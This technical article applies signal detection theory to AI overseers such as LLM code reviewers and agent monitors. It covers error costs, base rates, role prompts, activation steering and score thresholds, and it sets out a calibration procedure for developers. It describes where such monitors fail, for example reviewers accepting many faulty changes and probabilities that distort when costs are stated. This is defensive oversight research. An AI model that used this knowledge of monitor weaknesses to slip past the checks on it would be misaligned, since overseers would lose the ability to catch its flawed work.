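For the code reviewer with a d' of 2.56 and a base rate of 1%, a neutral criterion is best if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. The hostile examiner's criterion of −0.5 is best if a miss is as bad as about 360. The hostile examiner sends back about 1,160 more sound changes to catch six more bugs, so if the developers can choose only between these two settings, it is the better choice once a miss is worse than about 190 false alarms.

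An overseer with a low d', like a critic early in its training, needs an extreme criterion. If half of the items are flawed and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an overseer with a d' of 0.5 should set c at −4.6, where it flags almost everything. A role that only moves the criterion can't make such an overseer useful, because the developers could reject all the work without consulting it.

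### A ceiling on one error

Another method, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to set the highest acceptable rate for one error and then make the other as rare as possible. It doesn't require estimates of the base rate or of how bad each error is. If the code reviewer may flag at most 1% of sound changes, its criterion must be at least 1.05, and at 1.05 it catches 59% of the flawed ones. If it may miss at most 1% of flawed changes, its criterion can be no higher than −1.05, and at −1.05 it flags 41% of the sound ones.

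A ceiling on the false alarm rate is useful when a team knows how many changes it can recheck but not how much harm a missed bug would do. If the team can recheck only 100 of every 10,000 changes and flaws are rare, the ceiling is about 1%. A law or contract can also set the ceiling directly.

A limit on the miss rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody has stated one. At a base rate of 1%, a 1% limit is the best choice for the code reviewer only if a miss is about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a good way to check a limit that someone chose because it was a round number. If the reviewer's d' were 1, it would have to flag 91% of sound changes to meet the same limit. Verifying the limit with 95% confidence would take a test with 299 flaws and no misses.

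### When a defender is worth adding

Jeong and Lee's defence lawyer, which argues for the accused before a model gives its verdict, provides two operating points on their rewritten Chinese cases. Without the lawyer, the false-alarm rate is 53.21% and the miss rate is 3.93%. With it, they are 10.71% and 33.93%. Adding the lawyer therefore removes 42.5 percentage points of false alarms and adds 30 points of misses. It lowers the expected cost when

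(1 − b) × 0.425 × C_FA > b × 0.30 × C_miss,

or when C_miss/C_FA is below 1.42 × (1 − b)/b.

| Share of items that are flawed | The defender pays while a miss costs less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 false alarms |
| 10% | about 13 |
| 1% | about 140 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the defender is worth adding at a base rate of 1% but not at 10%. Jeong and Lee defend the tradeoff partly because false convictions fell more than false acquittals rose. That comparison is enough only if the two errors are equally bad and half of the defendants are guilty.

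They also cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, the defender is worth having unless more than 93% of the defendants are guilty. They weight the errors this way because a court can correct a false acquittal but cannot undo a false conviction. In AI oversight, a miss is often harder to undo than a false alarm, because someone can recheck flagged work, while a missed flaw may do permanent damage.

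Even where adding the defender reduces the total harm from errors, a setting between the two might be better. If misses and false alarms are weighted so that the two set-ups do equal harm on an even mixture of cases, a judge with the same d' of about 1.67 and the best criterion, −0.2, would do about a fifth less harm than either. For an even mixture, Jeong and Lee's milder lawyer, with 31% false alarms and about 7% misses, does the least harm of the three when a miss is between roughly 0.8 and 7 times as bad as a false alarm.

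All of this assumes that the error rates stay the same when the base rate changes. In practice, whatever changes the base rate often changes the items too. If programmers start running automatic tests before they submit code, fewer bugs reach the reviewer, but those that do are harder to find, so its miss rate rises.

The multiplier of 1.42 also varies between sets of cases. For the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, it is 2.1 on the second rewritten set and 3.2 on the real Korean judgments. Jeong and Lee found the real acquittals by searching for terms such as "self-defence" and "lack of proof", so these cases may contain more material for a defence than most. With Llama-3.1-8B on the real cases, where the defender had the opposite effect, adding the defender is worthwhile only if a miss is *more* than 0.37 × (1 − b)/b times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that applied the break-even point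 from the Chinese cases to Llama could therefore add the defender when it would be better to leave it out.

### Role wording and thresholds on scores

Assigning a role is an imprecise way to move the criterion. Each wording gives one operating point, and nobody can predict where it will be. The same sentence made one model flag many more correct mathematics solutions but had no measurable effect on other models. Adding a defender or a second reviewer also requires more model calls.

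If the overseer gives a score, developers can adjust the threshold in code in small steps, without running the model again. They can also set different thresholds for different severities, so that a possible data leak needs less evidence to be flagged than a possible typo. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can change the threshold as the stakes change.

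A threshold can only separate items that get different scores. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, Qwen's confidence hardly varied, so a threshold on it would have removed few of the model's false alarms. Models also tend to report round numbers. If half of the items score exactly 20%, moving the threshold from 19% to 21% changes half of the verdicts.

### Telling the model the costs

Another approach, which may be simpler, is to state in the prompt how bad each type of error is and let the model decide. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Policies Change Probabilities* with four code reviewers on changes to real programs. Each reported issue had one change that passed its tests and one that failed. The reviewers estimated the probability that a change would fail, then accepted or rejected it. One version of the prompt treated the two errors as equally bad, and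 the other treated accepting a bad change as ten times worse than rejecting a good one. Both versions included the resulting probability threshold.

The penalties for false alarms and misses should affect only the decision, but the reported probabilities changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary variation, since repeating an identical prompt changed them by about 10 to 13 points. The change beyond this variation was clear for three reviewers and uncertain for DeepSeek. In a smaller controlled comparison, three of the four reviewers reported *lower* risks when the penalty for a miss was higher, which made them more likely to accept a change.

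The table gives the cost per issue when a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Rejecting every change would cost 1.

| Reviewer | The model decides | Code applies the threshold to the model's probabilities | Code applies it to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
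| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than a rule that rejects everything. GPT-5.5's cost of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the faulty changes, even though its probabilities were the most accurate of the four when the prompt did not include costs. Three of the reviewers, including GPT-5.5, followed the threshold in 88% to 98% of their decisions, so their poor results came mostly from their probabilities. Mistral reported a probability exactly equal to the threshold in 37 of 80 cases, but in none of the matching cases where the prompt gave a different threshold. Kudum and colleagues changed the costs and the threshold together, so it is impossible to tell which change distorted the probabilities.

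The alternative system asks for the risk without mentioning error penalties, calibrates the answer on labelled changes, combines it with a separate monitor's score, and applies the threshold in code. With equal penalties for misses and false alarms, it accepted 58% to 68% of changes and had an average loss of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. These figures imply a d' of only 0.4 to 0.8. When the penalty for a miss was ten times as large, the system rejected everything, which is close to the best that such a weak overseer can do on an evenly split test set. If only 10% of changes were faulty, β would be 0.9 under the same penalties, and the best criterion would be nearly neutral.

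Small models can also make decisions that contradict the probabilities they have just stated. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters a description of a case and the costs of both errors. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions had this problem. Reasoning first reduced this to 5–8% for three of the larger models. Training on worked examples also helped, but less when a new problem described the costs in an unfamiliar way.

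Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. An overseer told that misses have a high cost, but not what a false alarm costs, will probably give a verdict anyway.

More capable models seem to handle such instructions better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) expressed the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to making a miss twice as costly as a false alarm. The most capable models behaved much more consistently across the three forms than weaker ones. Some weaker models still ranked the cases similarly in each form but did not put the threshold where the instructions required. Labelled examples could show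 where to move the threshold for these models. However, the four reviewers that Kudum and colleagues tested were not weak models, so capability alone does not guarantee that a model will use stated costs properly.

### Telling the model the base rate

Stating the base rate also moves the criterion, but often by the wrong amount. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer would have multiplied the odds that each text came from an AI by 16, a log-odds increase of ln 16, or 2.77. Six base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants, multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 4, which is 6% to 51% of the ideal increase in log-odds.

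After that training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, multiplying the odds by about 40 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted too little. Part of the increase arose because the trained models generally tend to give more extreme log-odds. The shift also depended on wording, with Gemma 3 4B's falling by almost half, from 10.65 to 5.61, when the sentence gave the share of human texts first.

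Developers can avoid this by doing the arithmetic outside the model. Kudum and colleagues tested this on a related problem, in which a reviewer had to account for a warning of known reliability. In 11 of 12 comparisons, calculating the warning's effect in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to do it.

### What moves sensitivity and what moves the criterion

Dong and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to change d' and c. They asked models whether it made sense to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and a fixed rule determined the right answers. A "yes" corresponds to an overseer's flag. Most models answered "yes" too rarely, and nearly all of them still did when the question was rephrased in five different ways.

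Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. In a separate test of when to call a tool, steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B called one from 37% to 55% and moved the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. The model's accuracy fell by three points. Dong and colleagues chose a steering strength that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so d' stayed stable in this test partly because of that choice.

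They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The training made the change permanent and, on six other tests, moved c in the same direction for every model they could score. The area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its old value on the five tests where they could measure it. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant and mostly fell where it had been too ready.

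Training on correct answers raised sensitivity. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, and the criterion moved close to where it should be. But the gain did not carry over to other tests, where training on shuffled answers had similar effects. To raise an overseer's sensitivity, a developer therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of work the overseer will check.

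A developer who needs only a different criterion doesn't have to assign a role. Steering five models towards "yes" on five tests lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, only one combination got worse. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word worked as well as this tuned steering on the tests where it was possible. Adding a constant is the same as moving a threshold, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

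### A procedure for developers

These results suggest the following procedure for deciding whether to use a role and where to set the criterion:

1. Collect work that is known to be sound and work that is known to be flawed, as similar as possible to what the overseer will check. Set some of each aside for a final test.
2. Run the overseer on the same items with a neutral prompt, a reworded neutral prompt and the role. Ask for a score as well as a verdict, and leave costs and base rates out of the prompt.
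3. Calculate both error rates, d' and c for each version. With error rates near 10%, 200 items of each kind give a 95% margin of about ±0.33 for d' and ±0.17 for c. With 25 of each kind, the margins are almost three times as wide.
4. Keep the role if d' rises by more than chance and rewording could explain. If only c changes, go back to the neutral prompt.
5. Work out c* for a plausible range of costs and base rates, or set a ceiling on one error.
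6. Move the criterion by the cheapest method that works. Try a threshold on the score first. If the scores carry too little information, use whichever wording comes closest.
7. Measure both error rates again on the items set aside, and repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the base rate changes.

The criterion needs attention even when a role raises d'. Suppose a role raises the code reviewer's d' from 2.56 to 2.8 but moves c from 0 to −1. At a base rate of 1%, with each miss counted as 100 false alarms, the total for 10,000 changes rises from the equivalent of about 1,990 false alarms to about 3,490. Keeping the role but moving c back to 0 lowers the total to about 1,610.

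Replacing a model with a newer version can also move the criterion a long way. Dong and colleagues tested two same-size releases of Mistral-Small-24B and found one clearly too reluctant to say "yes" and the other too ready. The best criterion also depends on the base rate of flaws. If that rate rises from 1% to 5%, the code reviewer's best criterion falls by about 0.64, which is more than its criterion shifted when it was assigned the role of hostile examiner. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking the false-alarm rate on work known to be good, which is easier to find than flawed work. That rate cannot reveal a rise in misses, so developers also need to add known flaws from time to time.

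### When nobody knows the cost of a disaster

The best criterion can be calculated without separate estimates of how often an AI agent will cause a disaster and how much harm one would do, neither of which is known. When flaws are rare, β is close to C_FA/(b × C_miss), and b × C_miss is the average harm per item if every flaw gets through. If disasters are ten times rarer but ten times worse, the best criterion is almost unchanged.

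A rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. *Bellman Language Models* includes a proof that an error in a probability does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. In the Mozilla example, estimating 30% when the truth is 50% makes no difference, because asking a person is the best choice in both cases. The same reasoning applies to estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one item in 10,000 is flawed, Jeong and Lee's defender is worth using as long as a miss is less than about 14,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At five minutes each, 14,000 false alarms take nearly 1,200 hours. A company may be unable to put a price on losing its customers' data and still be sure that the loss would be worse than 1,200 hours of work.

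If the uncertainty does span the threshold, the developers should use the average estimate of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For a code reviewer, if a miss is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the average is 550, which puts c at −0.67. This is closer to the best setting for 1,000 than to the one for 100, because excessive leniency does more harm than excessive strictness. Assuming 100 when the truth is 1,000 adds harm equal to about 6,000 false alarms for every 10,000 changes, while assuming 1,000 when the truth is 100 adds about 1,650.

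An average is little help when it depends almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. If 10,000 agent runs have passed without a disaster, the rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could be a thousand times lower. If the possible harm has no clear upper limit either, the formula can justify flagging everything. In that case, it is more practical to limit false alarms based on how many flags people can check properly. The team can put its remaining effort into raising d', so that the overseer misses less within that limit.

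*Removable Defects* argues that this detection effort need grow only with the logarithm of the harm, even though the miss rate has to fall in proportion as the harm rises. If one more check halves the misses, a thousandfold increase in harm requires about ten more checks. This is true only if every check adds independent evidence, and nine language-model judges that shared many of their errors were worth only about two independent ones. A different kind of check, such as running the code, is more likely to add independent evidence.

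Developers can also set separate evidence thresholds for different actions, so that their guess about how much harm a disaster would do affects only the few actions that could cause one. For example, an overseer can require very little evidence before it stops an agent from deleting a live database and much more before it blocks an edit to a draft.
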